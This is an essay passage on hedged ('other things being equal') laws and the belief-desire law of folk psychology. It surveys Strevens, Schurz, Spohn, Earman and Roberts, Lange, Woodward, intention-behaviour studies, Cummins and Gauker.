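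M's conditions are met when everything it needs is in place, nothing interferes with it, and nothing undoes its effect. The list of possible interferers may be endless, but Strevens thinks we can usually state the conditions briefly by saying what has to go right. For example, requiring that a person's brain receives enough blood excludes strokes, strangulation and many other interferers.

People can use the law without knowing these conditions. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found that certain pulsating stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud follow a formula connecting their brightness with the length of their cycle. She didn't know why they pulsated, but she could still intend her generalization to cover every star that varies by the same mechanism as the ones she had studied. Strevens notes that astronomers have found similar stars that break such a formula, and that they reclassified those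 stars and kept the formula after discovering that a different mechanism drives them.

Tom's neighbours can do the same by pointing to ordinary cases of people fetching things they want. Suppose one winter half the street wants beer but stays on the sofa, and the law looks false. Years later, someone discovers a sedative had been in the water. The neighbours would then conclude that those evenings had never counted against the law, although nobody could have known this at the time.

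This doesn't make the law vacuous, because M could work perfectly and produce something else. Strevens's example is the belief of many post-war economists that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose. The economists' claim is true of a mechanism in which people's expectations about inflation stay the same. But they were talking about the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies, in which expectations change, so their claim was false. The belief-desire law could be false in a similar way. If people went to the refrigerator out of habit whenever the advertisements came on, whether or not they wanted anything, the want would play no part in M.

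Tom's promise is a harder case than it looks, because the mechanism that turns wants into attempts presumably weighs them against one another. When Tom stays put to keep his promise, the mechanism seems to have worked as it should. His staying would then be a real counterinstance, as a naturally white raven, unlike a bleached one, would be to "ravens are black." The best solution is to count the absence of a stronger opposing want among M's conditions. Strevens's theory allows this, since he identifies a mechanism by the factors that explain its result, and Tom's getting up is explained partly by his wanting nothing else more. The hedge then treats his decision to keep the promise the same way as the stroke, even though only the stroke is a breakdown.

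### If there is no single mechanism

Leavitt's method works only if a single mechanism produces all or nearly all of the examples. Reaching for a glass, keeping to a diet and choosing a university may not have much in common.

Strevens uses diabetes as an example. In type 1 the body cannot produce insulin, while in type 2 it usually produces insulin but its cells do not use it effectively. A doctor who didn't know this might have said that diabetes raises blood sugar, other things being equal. The doctor would have been referring unknowingly to two mechanisms that work under different conditions. Strevens thinks the sentence is still useful. We could take its hedge to require the conditions for both mechanisms, or for whichever one the patient has. The belief-desire law could survive in the same way if wants lead to action by two or three routes.

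Victorian doctors used the diagnosis of hysteria to explain faintness, insomnia and irritability in women, but these symptoms had many unrelated causes. The hedge in "Hysteria causes insomnia, other things being equal" therefore has no mechanism to refer to, and Strevens concludes that the sentence is semantically defective rather than false. He says the same of sentences in phlogiston theory. If acting on a want were like hysteria, the hedge in the belief-desire law would also have nothing to refer to, and the law would be defective rather than false, which an eliminativist could welcome.

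A realist can reply that a mechanism in Strevens's sense can be made up of scattered events, as in a stock-market crash, and need not be a single piece of machinery. Two events have the same mechanism if they have the same explanation, and a good explanation leaves out differences that don't matter. So very different processes in different brains could count as one mechanism if "he wanted it and thought this was the way to get it" correctly explains what each person did. This would help with Schiffer's worry about the variety of realizers. But eliminativists deny that such explanations are ever correct, so a realist needs another argument that the mechanism exists.

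Strevens's account also doesn't require the mechanism to succeed often. On his view, "Sperm fertilize eggs" is true because a sperm is almost certain to succeed when all the conditions are right, even though the conditions hardly ever are. He adds only that if we mention a quantity, we should say "some sperm" rather than "all sperm". By the same standard, the belief-desire law could be true of people who hardly ever tried to get what they wanted.

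### What normally happens

Other philosophers read the hedge as "normally", because they think a hedged law should not be compatible with constant failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their objection with the sentence "there are no clouds in the sky", hedged to exclude anything that would produce clouds. The hedged sentence is true even in a town where it rains every day, but nobody there should assert it.

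Gerhard Schurz develops this idea in *What is 'normal'?* (2001), where he calls generalizations of the form "if A, then normally B" normic laws. The belief-desire law becomes:

People who want q and believe that doing a is the best means to q normally try to do a.

Schurz holds that such a law implies that most people in this position try to do a. The law allows a few exceptions, but it would be false if most people didn't try. Lipton objects to translating "other things being equal" as "most", because many hedged laws have no instances at all. No planet moves in a perfect ellipse, for example, so it can't be true that most of them do. Schurz can accept this, because he applies his account to biology, psychology and the social sciences and not to physics. Physicists arrive at an ideal planet by leaving things out, whereas normal birds exist and can fly because of their complicated anatomy.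 A normal person likewise has hundreds of wants and beliefs, so a psychologist doesn't have to imagine Tom with only one.

But why should what is normal for a living thing also be what happens in most cases? Schurz argues from evolution, in a broad sense that includes the evolution of cultures:

1. Living things and their products are self-regulating systems, or come from such systems.
2. A self-regulating system survives only by staying within a certain range of states, which its regulatory mechanisms restore after disturbances.
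3. These mechanisms are imperfect, so the system sometimes leaves that range.
4. If it left the range most of the time, it would not have survived.
5. So such systems are in their normal states in most cases and at most times.

The argument is convincing for body temperature, since a mammal that was usually too cold would soon die. It is less convincing for wants, because people have to act on hunger to survive but could ignore most of their other wants and live to old age. Natural selection can also preserve something that nearly always fails, such as sperm, as long as it succeeds often enough. Schurz could reply that an unsuccessful sperm doesn't take its owner out of the range he needs to survive. This seems right, but Tom's failure to fetch a beer doesn't take him out of that range either.

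Whether the normic law is true also depends on which wants we count. On the sofa, Tom wants to have a beer, ring his sister and mend the tap, and he has a view about the best way to do each, but he can't do all three at once. If we count every want at every moment, Davidson was probably right to suspect that people hardly ever act on their reasons, and the normic law is false. If we count only his strongest want, or ask whether he acts on each want eventually, the law is much more likely to be true. Schurz's argument gives no basis for choosing between these ways of counting.

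Even if the normic law is true, it may not explain Tom's action. Gunnar Schumann argues, against Schurz, that we do not rely on normic laws when we explain actions by people's goals and their beliefs about means. He also thinks Schurz misread Dray's account of historical explanation as an appeal to such laws. Schumann's objection revives the dispute between Dray and Churchland, which weakening the law to a normic one does not settle.

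The word "normal" causes a further difficulty. Keller (2025) argues that it is ambiguous between a statistical and a normative sense, against Jon Bebb, who had found no reason to think so. *Folk Judgments of Normality* proposes that people mix the average with the ideal when they judge what is normal, and tests this in three experiments. So when Tom's neighbour says that people normally go after what they want, she may partly mean that they ought to. To that extent, her claim could hold even in a town where most people don't.

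### Drawing a conclusion and withdrawing it

Wolfgang Spohn also connects hedges with normality, but he applies the word "normal" to the background conditions. He reads "other things being equal" as "other things being normal", and he counts conditions as normal if they usually hold in the small region of space and time we inhabit. For example, Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds under normal conditions, where the spring is well made and nobody has overstretched it. Spohn thinks the rules of folk psychology hold under normal conditions too.

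He represents normality by giving each possible world a whole number, called its rank. The most normal worlds have rank 0, worlds with exceptional conditions have rank 1, worlds with exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2, and so on. The ranks describe the beliefs of a rational person, who expects, or at least does not rule out, the conditions in worlds of rank 0. The belief-desire law is true in such a ranking if and only if everyone with the want and the belief makes the attempt in every world of rank 0.

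Here is a small ranking for Tom, who in every world listed believes that walking to the refrigerator is the best way to get a beer:

| Rank | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tom wants a beer, has made no promise, and tries to walk to the refrigerator. |
| 1 | Tom wants a beer, has promised his daughter not to drink, and stays on the sofa. |
| 2 | Tom wants a beer and has promised not to drink, but his daughter has released him from the promise, and he tries to walk to the refrigerator. |

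Assume that all other worlds in which he wants a beer have rank 3 or higher. To find out what to expect, look at the lowest-ranked worlds that fit what you know:

1. You know only that Tom wants a beer and believes that walking to the refrigerator is the best way to get one. The lowest-ranked world that fits has rank 0, so you conclude that he will try to walk there.
2. You learn about the promise. The lowest-ranked world that fits now has rank 1, so you withdraw your conclusion and expect him to stay.
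3. You learn that his daughter has released him. Now the lowest-ranked world that fits has rank 2, so you expect him to try after all.

Your ranking hasn't changed, and the belief-desire law remains true in it. In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, and logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Reasoning with "normally" is nonmonotonic, because new information can make us withdraw a conclusion without showing that any premise was false. Nonmonotonicity also blocks the contradiction that Mott derived from Tom's promise, because "people who want a beer normally go and get one" doesn't imply that people who want a beer and have promised not to drink normally go and get one.

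The same pattern can arise with probabilities. Suppose Tom wants a beer on 100 evenings and has promised not to drink on 10 of them. He tries to get one on 88 of the 90 evenings without a promise, and stays on the sofa on 9 of the 10 evenings with a promise. So when he wants a beer, he tries to get one 89% of the time, but when he has also promised not to drink, he stays on the sofa 90% of the time. Both generalizations are highly probable, though they lead to opposite predictions about an evening with a promise.

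Some inferences remain safe. If people with Tom's want and belief normally try to walk to the refrigerator, and also normally stand up, then those who do stand up will normally try to walk there. If one premise fails in 5 per cent of cases and the other in 10 per cent, the conclusion fails in at most 15 per cent. The ranking and probability approaches agree on which inferences of this kind are valid, and logicians call the rules for them system P. *Non-Monotonic Reasoning from an Evolution-Theoretic Perspective* (2005) reports an experiment in which people's intuitive reasoning agreed well with the basic patterns of system P.

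Because a ranking describes someone's beliefs, two people can disagree about whether the law holds without either making a logical mistake. A neighbour who had met only very lethargic people might give rank 0 to worlds where Tom stays on the sofa. Spohn defines normal conditions as those that usually obtain near us, which gives her a reason to change her ranking when she learns more, but the ranking doesn't make the law true of Tom.

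A ranking also doesn't guarantee that anyone can replace "normally" with a definite condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is that an atom of caesium-137 normally decays within 60 years. About three quarters of them do, but, as with radium, nothing distinguishes those that do from the rest in advance. So "people normally act on their wants" could be true even if chance plays a part and no completer exists.

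### Three cases compared

If Tom is paralysed but doesn't know it, he may still try to stand, which is all the law predicts. If he does know, he won't believe that walking is the best way to get a beer, so the law doesn't apply. The table therefore uses a stroke that leaves him still wanting the beer and believing that walking is the best way to get it, but unable even to try. In the population, most people who want something and have a belief about how to get it don't try to get it.

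| Reading | Tom distracted by the telephone | Tom paralysed and unable to try | Most people fail to act on their desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency | The law holds. He has the tendency, but it doesn't show. | The law holds if the stroke blocks the tendency, and is false if it destroys it. | The law can be true if everyone has the tendency and something usually blocks it. |
| Mechanism | The case is outside the law, because the call interrupts the mechanism. | The case is outside the law, because the mechanism lacks something it needs. | The law can be true if the mechanism exists but its conditions seldom hold. |
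| Normic law | He is an exception, which the law allows. | He is an exception, which the law allows. | The law is false. |
| Ranked worlds | The law holds if the call is an abnormal condition. | The law holds, since strokes are abnormal. | The law is false for anyone who knows that such failures are usual there. |

The tendency reading has trouble with paralysis because dispositions can be lost. A dried-out rubber band is no longer elastic, and after a bad enough stroke Tom may no longer have any tendency to act on his want. Rupert would say that the want still produces its force and that only the law of composition has failed. But if nothing could ever make that force show, it is hard to see how having it differs from lacking it.

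The population case matters most to the realists' argument from successful prediction. That argument requires predictions to succeed most of the time, which neither a tendency nor a mechanism guarantees. It also requires beliefs and desires to be responsible for the success, which a high frequency doesn't guarantee. A storm normally follows a falling barometer, for example, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Strevens allows that a hedge can do more than one job, so a realist could claim both that beliefs and desires lead to attempts through a mechanism and that they do so in most cases. This combined claim is stronger than either part alone and could be false in more ways.

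## Whether hedged generalizations can be tested and count as laws

Earman and Roberts had already doubted that anyone had saved hedged laws from triviality. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), they and Sheldon Smith argue that putting "other things being equal" in front of an unproblematic scientific claim makes it untestable. They conclude that there are no hedged laws, in psychology or anywhere else.

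### Lazy hedges and the laws of physics

Some hedges only abbreviate a condition that could be stated in full. In the rule for heated bars, for example, "other things being equal" means that no external stress acts on the bar. Earman and Roberts call this the lazy sense of the phrase and don't object to it, because the rule is as testable as any other once the condition is written out.

Sometimes a speaker cannot spell out the conditions in a hedge. Perhaps nobody has discovered them yet, in which case Earman and colleagues recommend more research rather than philosophical analysis. But the conditions may also form an indefinitely large set, which nobody could write down even with complete knowledge. Earman and colleagues' argument concerns hedges of this second kind, and the belief-desire law seems to have one, at least if we have to state it in psychological terms.

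Philosophers often defend psychology's hedges by saying that even physics needs them. Earman and colleagues reply that this confuses the laws of physics with their applications. The claim that planets move in ellipses does need a qualification, but physicists derive it from Newton's laws together with the assumption that there are only two bodies, and it is not a law that there are only two bodies. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

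F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The equation has no term for time, so by itself it implies nothing about how a planet moves. An electric charge on the planet could change its path without making the equation false.

Cartwright objected that only the total force on a body is real, so there is no separate gravitational force for the law to describe. But a bathroom scale seems to measure one. The scale pushes back on a person standing on it, so the total force on her is about zero, yet it still shows her weight. Earman and Roberts add that Einstein's law of gravitation relates the curvature of space and time to matter and energy without referring to forces, and that physicists assert it without a ceteris paribus clause. When physicists find exceptions that a fundamental theory can't accommodate, they look for a new theory.

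This is a claim about what physicists assert, and the laws they assert may be false. It still weakens the defence of psychology by analogy with physics, since a psychologist can't cite Newton's law of gravitation as a respectable law with an indefinite hedge.

### Why an indefinite hedge might prevent testing

Suppose someone proposes that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and then finds an F. Earman and colleagues argue as follows:

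1. The proposal doesn't imply that this F is a G, because other things may not be equal.
2. It doesn't give a probability that this F is a G either, because it includes no estimate of how often other things fail to be equal.
3. We could add the assumption that other things are equal in this case. If we can state that assumption in a form that we can check, we can put it in place of the hedge, and we then have a strict law.
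4. If we can't, the prediction depends on an assumption that nobody can test, so the test isn't an honest one.

They call this objection decisive, but put less weight on the lack of an agreed account of what hedged laws mean, because people can use a phrase meaningfully before philosophers have analysed it.

Earman and colleagues think that a correlation confirms only a precise statistical claim about some population, so psychologists can't confirm hedged laws by finding correlations. Explaining the exceptions doesn't confirm a hedged law either, as the example of the conducting spheres showed. In their view, if we have both a strong correlation and good explanations of the exceptions, we know something valuable, but adding "and, other things being equal, Fs are Gs" gives us no further prediction.

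They think that we can defend even counterfactuals without the hedged law. One example is the claim that if the water in this cup had come from the Atlantic, it would be salty. We can defend this by pointing out that nearly all water from the Atlantic is salty, that the rest has usually been purified, and that this water hasn't been.

The doubtful step in the argument against testing is the third. We can check whether anything is interfering on a particular evening without having a complete list of possible interferers to replace the hedge. Tom's flatmate may have good evidence that he is healthy, undistracted and bound by no conflicting promise, and she may predict that he will try to get the beer he wants. If he doesn't try, and nobody can find anything that resembles a recognized interferer, the failure counts against the belief-desire law.

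Earman and Roberts worry that such judgements are too easy to adjust. A whole scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference as the data come in. Astrologers defend "birth time determines personality, other things being equal" by claiming that only they have the tacit knowledge of when it applies. Lange answers that an explicit hypothesis doesn't guarantee honesty either. Chemists who had explicitly exempted polymers from the rule of fixed proportions could still have classified DNA as a polymer to save the rule. Other chemists could have explained why they were wrong by pointing out that polymers consist of many identical small units and DNA does not. The runner who blames his slow mile on the third Sunday in March can't give a comparable reason for counting the date as interference, as a muddy track would be.

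This seems right for familiar interferers. Earman and colleagues suspect that their reply to Pietroski and Rey also works against Lange, though they admit that showing this would take more work. They would have to show that people who can give reasons case by case are still testing no more than a set of separate statistical claims.

### The role left for psychology

An oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal. On the view of Earman and colleagues, this sentence states no law. But if we ask her why she doesn't say that smoking prevents cancer, she can tell us that lung cancer is more common among smokers, and that in the laboratory, compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate. Both claims are testable, and the hedged sentence may be a short, imprecise way of stating them. Or she may use it to say that such evidence exists and to express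 her commitment to explaining cancers by smoking.

The belief-desire law would then be a summary of what people have found out about wants and actions, or an expression of commitment to explaining actions by wants and beliefs. Earman and Roberts describe hedged laws as parts of a "work in progress" and compare them to Michael Faraday's statements about lines of force, which pointed towards the laws of electrodynamics without being laws themselves.

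Earman and Roberts don't think this makes psychology a second-rate science. The sociologist Jeffery Paige studied the political activity of farm workers between 1948 and 1970. After controlling for other factors, he found how it varied with economic relations between those who cultivated the land and those who did not. Earman and Roberts think a result like this can help explain particular political events without being a law. In their later paper with Smith, they call it a "hunch" that explanation and prediction don't always require laws, and they say philosophers still need to work out how explanation and prediction can do without them.

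### Kowalenko and the benefits of nuts

Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, replies that scientists test hedged generalizations routinely, and takes his example from nutrition. Large studies have followed people for years and recorded what they ate and which illnesses they developed. Women who often ate nuts had a 34 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease and, in another study, a 29 per cent lower risk of type 2 diabetes. But they may also have smoked less or weighed less. Researchers deal with this by regression, which in its simplest form fits an equation to the data:

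Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ... + bₚXₚ + e

Here Y is the outcome, X₁ is the quantity of nuts, and the other Xs are factors such as age, weight and smoking. The last term, e, is the part of the outcome that the equation leaves unexplained. The number b₁ is the change in the expected outcome when X₁ goes up by one unit and the other Xs stay the same. The researchers hold weight constant only in the calculation, not in the people they study.

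Kowalenko takes "other things being equal, eating nuts lowers women's risk of heart disease by 34 per cent" to mean that the risk falls by this much if the factors in the study's equation stay the same or within a certain range. The hedge in a similar claim about nuts and diabetes covers a different list of factors, because the researchers controlled for different ones. Anyone can test either claim by comparing two groups that are alike in the listed factors but eat different quantities of nuts.

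This shows that some hedged claims are testable, but Earman and his colleagues never denied that claims like these are. Kowalenko concedes that they would accept the test but deny that the hedge is genuine. Earman and Roberts had already said that nothing is wrong with a hedged sentence that is shorthand for a statistical result, but that its hedge is lazy.

The listed factors also don't quite give the whole content of the hedge. Nuts can kill people who are allergic to them, but according to Kowalenko, researchers usually remove such cases before they fit the equation, because they already know about allergies. He mentions this to show that scientists don't need to list every interferer. It does show that, but it also means that what the hedge excludes depends partly on the researchers' judgement about whom to leave out, much as Lange describes.

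Regression compares people while holding other factors constant, so it tests comparative hedges. But the belief-desire law has an exclusive hedge, and no value of b₁ would show whether everyone who wants a beer tries to get one when nothing interferes.

Kowalenko has a better argument against the idea that some hedges can never be completed. Scientists have often mistaken the limits of their own knowledge for limits on what anyone could know, and he thinks we can't tell a hedge that is impossible to complete from one that nobody has completed yet. If so, we shouldn't assume that the hedge on the belief-desire law is impossible to complete. But the possibility that someone will complete it later doesn't help a psychologist test the law now.

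### Lange on laws that are good enough

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature (PV = k). Lange points out that its discoverers didn't know about the size of gas molecules or the forces between them, both of which cause small departures from the law. Their hedge could not have excluded these unknown factors, so even the hedged law was not strictly true. But at fairly low pressures and high temperatures it was reliable, meaning that it led people to conclusions close enough to the truth for their purposes. Earman and Roberts would say that Boyle's law is false but a useful approximation, and that a hedge adds nothing to it.

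Lange's proposal makes the hedge much shorter. People who use a law need to know only the interferers that are common enough, and have large enough effects, to make its predictions too inaccurate for their purposes. Tom's neighbours need to allow for promises and telephone calls, but they may not need to mention strokes, since ignoring strokes would rarely mislead them about who will fetch a beer.

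But reliability doesn't distinguish laws from accidents, because an accidental generalization can be perfectly reliable. Lange uses stability to distinguish them. He applies it to sets of truths that include everything that follows logically from their members. Such a set is stable if all its members would still have held, closely enough for the purposes of the discussion, under every supposition logically consistent with the whole set.

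Suppose a set includes the accidental truth that all the wires on a table are copper but omits the accidental truth that all the pears on a tree are ripe. Suppose also that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe. This supposition is consistent with the set, since an unripe pear would be enough to make it true. But we have no reason to think that, had it been true, all the wires would still have been copper. The set is therefore unstable, and Lange thinks the same argument works against any set that includes some accidental truths but not all of them. The set of all truths is stable, but only trivially, because no false supposition is consistent with it. The laws of nature form a set that is nontrivially stable.

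Lange makes two changes for sciences like the study of tides, in which a few large causes explain most of what happens. The set may include generalizations that are reliable but not strictly true, and its members have to survive only the suppositions that interest the science. His main example is a rule about islands. Ecologists have suggested that, other things being equal, the number of species S in some group of animals depends on the area A of the island:

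S = cAᶻ

where c and z are positive constants for that group of animals and islands. If the Earth had had no magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life, and the rule would have failed. But ecologists who study islands don't ask what would have happened without a magnetic field, so this doesn't count against the rule as a law of their science.

The rule could also hold in hypothetical cases that break the laws of physics. If birds had had organs that slightly weakened gravity, small islands would still have been small targets for birds that had lost their way. Lange concludes that if the rule is a law, the laws of physics aren't what make it one. He leaves open whether it is a law, because island life may have too many important causes for any simple rule to be reliable.

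A similar case for the belief-desire law would begin with suppositions that interest people who explain each other's actions. If Tom had thought the beer was in the cellar, or had wanted tea, the law would still have been a good guide to what he tried to do. It might also have been a good guide if the chemistry of nerve cells had been slightly different, even in ways that the laws of physics rule out. This gives some content to the stronger view that Loewer attributed to Fodor, that psychology has laws over and above those of physics. One can accept Lange's account of their independence without supposing that anything in Tom's head disobeys physics.

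Lange's account is weak in relying so heavily on a science's purposes, because the science's practitioners could protect a poor generalization by losing interest in every supposition under which it fails. His condition is demanding only if the purposes are fixed independently of the generalization. Ecologists have independent purposes, such as planning nature reserves, and so do Tom's neighbours, who want to know what he will do when several of his wants conflict. Whether the belief-desire law is reliable enough for them depends on how people behave.

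Earman and Roberts criticized Lange's view that laws are rules for drawing inferences and not statements of fact. Earman and colleagues say in a note that by 2002 the two thought this view "might be exactly right" for hedged laws, though not for the laws of fundamental physics.

### Woodward on invariance

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, drops the requirement that explanations use laws. In his view, an explanation shows how one thing would change if we changed another. A generalization can do this if it is invariant, meaning it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and still holds under at least some interventions.

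An intervention is an idealized experiment. Let X be the supposed cause and Y the supposed effect. An intervention on X has to meet four conditions, which in simplified form are:

1. It changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to it.
2. According to the generalization under test, this change in X should change Y.
3. It affects Y only through X, if at all, and doesn't alter how Y depends on its other causes.
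4. It isn't correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

Suppose doctors test whether a drug cures a disease. If they give it to the healthier patients, they violate the fourth condition. If patients recover because learning that they are getting the drug makes them hopeful, the experiment violates the third.

The conditions also explain what is wrong with treating a falling barometer as a cause of storms, when low pressure causes both. Woodward imagines someone who chooses a reading at random and nails the needle there. Storms would no longer follow low readings, so the generalization connecting them is not invariant under this intervention and doesn't explain the storms.

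Invariance comes in degrees, since one generalization may hold under a wider range of changes than another. A generalization may also be invariant within some domain but have exceptions outside it. Woodward therefore rejects the idea that every generalization must be either a law or an accident. In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (2002), he concludes that we should stop treating the generalizations of the special sciences as hedged laws, and he calls the main attempts to analyse such laws "complete failures".

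Woodward's test is less demanding than Lange's stability because it requires a particular generalization to survive only some interventions, rather than a whole set of generalizations to survive every relevant supposition. It is also easier to apply to people, because psychologists can run experiments that come close to Woodward's conditions.

### Changing people's intentions

Much of the relevant research concerns intentions. Health psychologists ask people whether they intend to exercise or use sunscreen, and later find out what they did. Several of their theories treat intention as the state closest to action. Intending differs from wanting, but if wants and beliefs lead to attempts, they plausibly do so by producing intentions.

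McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation between intention and behaviour of 0.53. Squaring this gives 0.28, so intentions account for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. But a common cause could produce such a correlation, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. People who have exercised for years may intend to exercise because it is their habit, and the habit may also get them to the gym.

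Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore looked for experiments that changed intentions. They included a study only if the experimenters had randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group, the treatment had significantly strengthened the relevant intention, and the experimenters had then compared the two groups' behavior. They found 47 such tests.

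The results are in units of d, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Webb and Sheeran found an average difference of d = 0.66 in intention and d = 0.36 in behaviour. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves with the same spread in each group. If we pick one person at random from each group, the treated person will have the stronger intention about 68 per cent of the time and will do more of the intended behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. Both figures would be 50 per cent if the treatment had no effect.

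Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions influence behaviour, but that people have less intentional control over it than the earlier correlations suggested. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* adds that statistical simulations also support the conclusion that changing intentions doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. McDermott finds the experimental evidence less convincing than the correlations, and contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with that of a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau (2012).

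Other experiments try to change states that come before intentions and are closer to the wants and beliefs in the belief-desire law. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, collected 193 randomized experimental tests that tried to change people's attitudes to a behaviour, the norms they perceived, or their confidence that they could do it. An attitude resembles a desire, and this kind of confidence is a belief. Experiments like these can therefore test the route from wants and beliefs through intentions to behaviour, while Webb and Sheeran's review covers only the step from intentions to behaviour.

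### What the gap shows about the hedge

Webb and Sheeran's result suggests that intentions are not like the barometer needle, because behaviour changed when experimenters changed intentions. It doesn't quite prove this, because random assignment deals with Woodward's fourth condition but not the third. A talk that strengthens people's intention to exercise may also tell them where the nearest gym is, and some may go for that reason. If so, the effect of intention itself is smaller than 0.36.

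Effect sizes don't measure how often intentions fail, so the two numbers don't show that nearly half of them do. On a common way of converting d into odds, 0.36 could represent a rise in the proportion of people who act from 10 to about 18 per cent, or from 80 to about 88 per cent. Most people don't act in the first case, even after treatment, and most would act in the second without it. We therefore can't tell from the average effect whether people normally do what they intend, as a normic law would require.

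A more useful approach is to divide people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted, as Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran did in a study that Prestwich describes. Some people intend to do something and don't, while others do it without having intended to. Only the first case resembles a counterexample to the belief-desire law, since the law doesn't imply that people do only what they want to do.

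Even then, someone who intended to exercise and didn't may not be a counterexample to the belief-desire law. She may have changed her mind before the day came, or gone to the gym and found it closed. The law concerns what people try to do while they have the desire and the belief, but these studies usually measure what they did some time later.

Still, few of the participants had probably had strokes, so what kept them from acting on their intentions must mostly have been ordinary things such as forgetting, tiredness and other wants. The hedge on the belief-desire law therefore has to cover things that happen to healthy people every week, not only rare breakdowns outside psychology. A neighbour who ignored these things would often be wrong about what people will do.

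Psychologists can investigate these ordinary interferers. Webb and Sheeran identified several factors that affect how closely behaviour follows intention, including features of the treatments and of the methods used to study them. Such research specifies part of what the hedge covers, but not all of it. It also fits the description of hedged laws as work in progress, since each discovery adds a definite claim about when intentions have larger or smaller effects.

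### How much depends on the word "law"

Everyone in this dispute can accept Webb and Sheeran's findings. Earman and his colleagues would call them precise statistical results, Woodward would call the connection between intention and behaviour invariant within limits, and Kowalenko could call it a hedged law. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* defends hedged causal laws by adapting Woodward's definition of causation, and claims that this is compatible with his thesis that there are no hedged laws. If both claims can be true, "law" must mean something different in each.

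Some disagreement would remain even if we stopped using the word "law." Someone who asserts the belief-desire law expects it to hold for people nobody has studied and for wants no psychologist has tested, whereas someone who asserts only the results of 47 experiments makes no claim about unstudied people. Earman and colleagues allow that evidence from one population may support a statistical claim about a broader class of populations, but then we should be able to say which class. Lange thinks we can reasonably extend a generalization without specifying its exact limits in advance, as long as we can give reasons when a doubtful case comes up. He also thinks psychology could have laws whose necessity doesn't derive from physics, which is a claim about how the world would have been under other suppositions, not about how to use a word.

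The choice between these views matters less to an intentional realist than it seems. If changing what people want changes what they do, then wants cause behaviour, whether or not a law connects the two. In that case, Churchland's premise that explanations presuppose laws would be false, and a realist would no longer need to defend a hedged law against the charge that it is vacuous.

Fodor would have more to lose, because his theory of content also depends on laws. He could try replacing those laws with connections between beer and thoughts that are invariant under intervention. But the disjunction problem would remain, because swapping the beer in Tom's glass for cider would often leave his thought unchanged.

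## Predicting people without belief-desire laws

Most philosophers who debate the hedge assume that people predict one another with belief-desire generalizations. Even Davidson, who denied that psychology has strict laws, used hedged ones to explain how mental events can cause anything, as Silva notes in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and the Human Sciences* (2012). Fodor's confidence in such predictions rested on cases like one that Andrews quotes in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012). A stranger telephones Fodor in New York and asks him to lecture in Arizona next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight, and days later the two men meet at the airport. Fodor credited this to "good old commonsense belief/desire psychology".

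One can doubt this because psychologists may not explain anything by citing laws, and because the stranger at the airport may never have thought about Fodor's beliefs and desires.

### Laws as things to be explained

The first doubt is the subject of a paper by Cummins, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* His target is Hempel's view that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and initial conditions. One of his counterexamples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

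λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula is accurate, but nobody thinks it explains why the line is there.

Cummins thinks all of psychology's laws hold only for systems with a particular constitution, and points out that psychologists usually call these laws effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear the consonant the mouth seems to be making. Calling this the McGurk effect doesn't explain why it happens. We explain such laws by describing how the systems that obey them work.

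Psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Cummins uses two calculating machines to distinguish capacities from incidental effects. One multiplies by the method children learn at school. The other adds repeatedly, so it takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Both machines have the capacity to multiply, and the timing is a side effect of how the second one does it. To explain the capacity, one analyses it into simpler capacities and shows how they are organized, as one explains a factory's output by the tasks along its assembly line.

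On this view the belief-desire law, if it is true, describes something that creatures like us do, and psychologists still have to explain how we do it. Cummins doesn't conclude that beliefs and desires are unreal. He considers explanation by belief, desire and intention the most familiar of psychology's models, and finds it amazingly powerful. But he worries that such an explanation may describe only one way of producing the behaviour, when the brain uses another.

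Cummins's claim that laws never explain seems too strong. On Woodward's account of explanation, the McGurk effect explains why a particular person heard "da", since she would have heard something else with her eyes shut. But it doesn't explain how her brain combines sight and sound, which is what Cummins wants to know.

Cummins is more convincing when he separates prediction from explanation. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. (Cummins adds that Newton's explanation didn't improve the predictions, but this overlooks later methods that use the motions of the moon and sun to determine the timing of the tides' components.) So even if the belief-desire law explained nothing, a neighbour could still use it to predict Tom's behaviour, as sailors used the tables to predict the tides.

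### Whether there is any such regularity

In *The Belief-Desire Law* (2005), Christopher Gauker argues that there is no law that people do what they believe will satisfy their desires, other things being equal, and that decision theory does not support the idea that there is one.

In an example from Andrews, Curt is looking at fifteen flavours of ice cream, ten of which he likes. He wants a delicious cone and believes any of the ten would make one. No flavour is the best means to what he wants, so we can't use the belief-desire law to predict which he will order. But if he has ordered pistachio 80 per cent of the time, pistachio is a good guess.

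A decision theorist would say that pistachio has the highest utility for Curt. But if the only evidence for this is that he keeps ordering it, the claim about utility just restates what he has ordered. The theory's bolder predictions failed for Kahneman and Tversky's subjects. So decision theory can't simply be used to make the everyday law precise, although this doesn't show that wants and beliefs have no regular connection with action.

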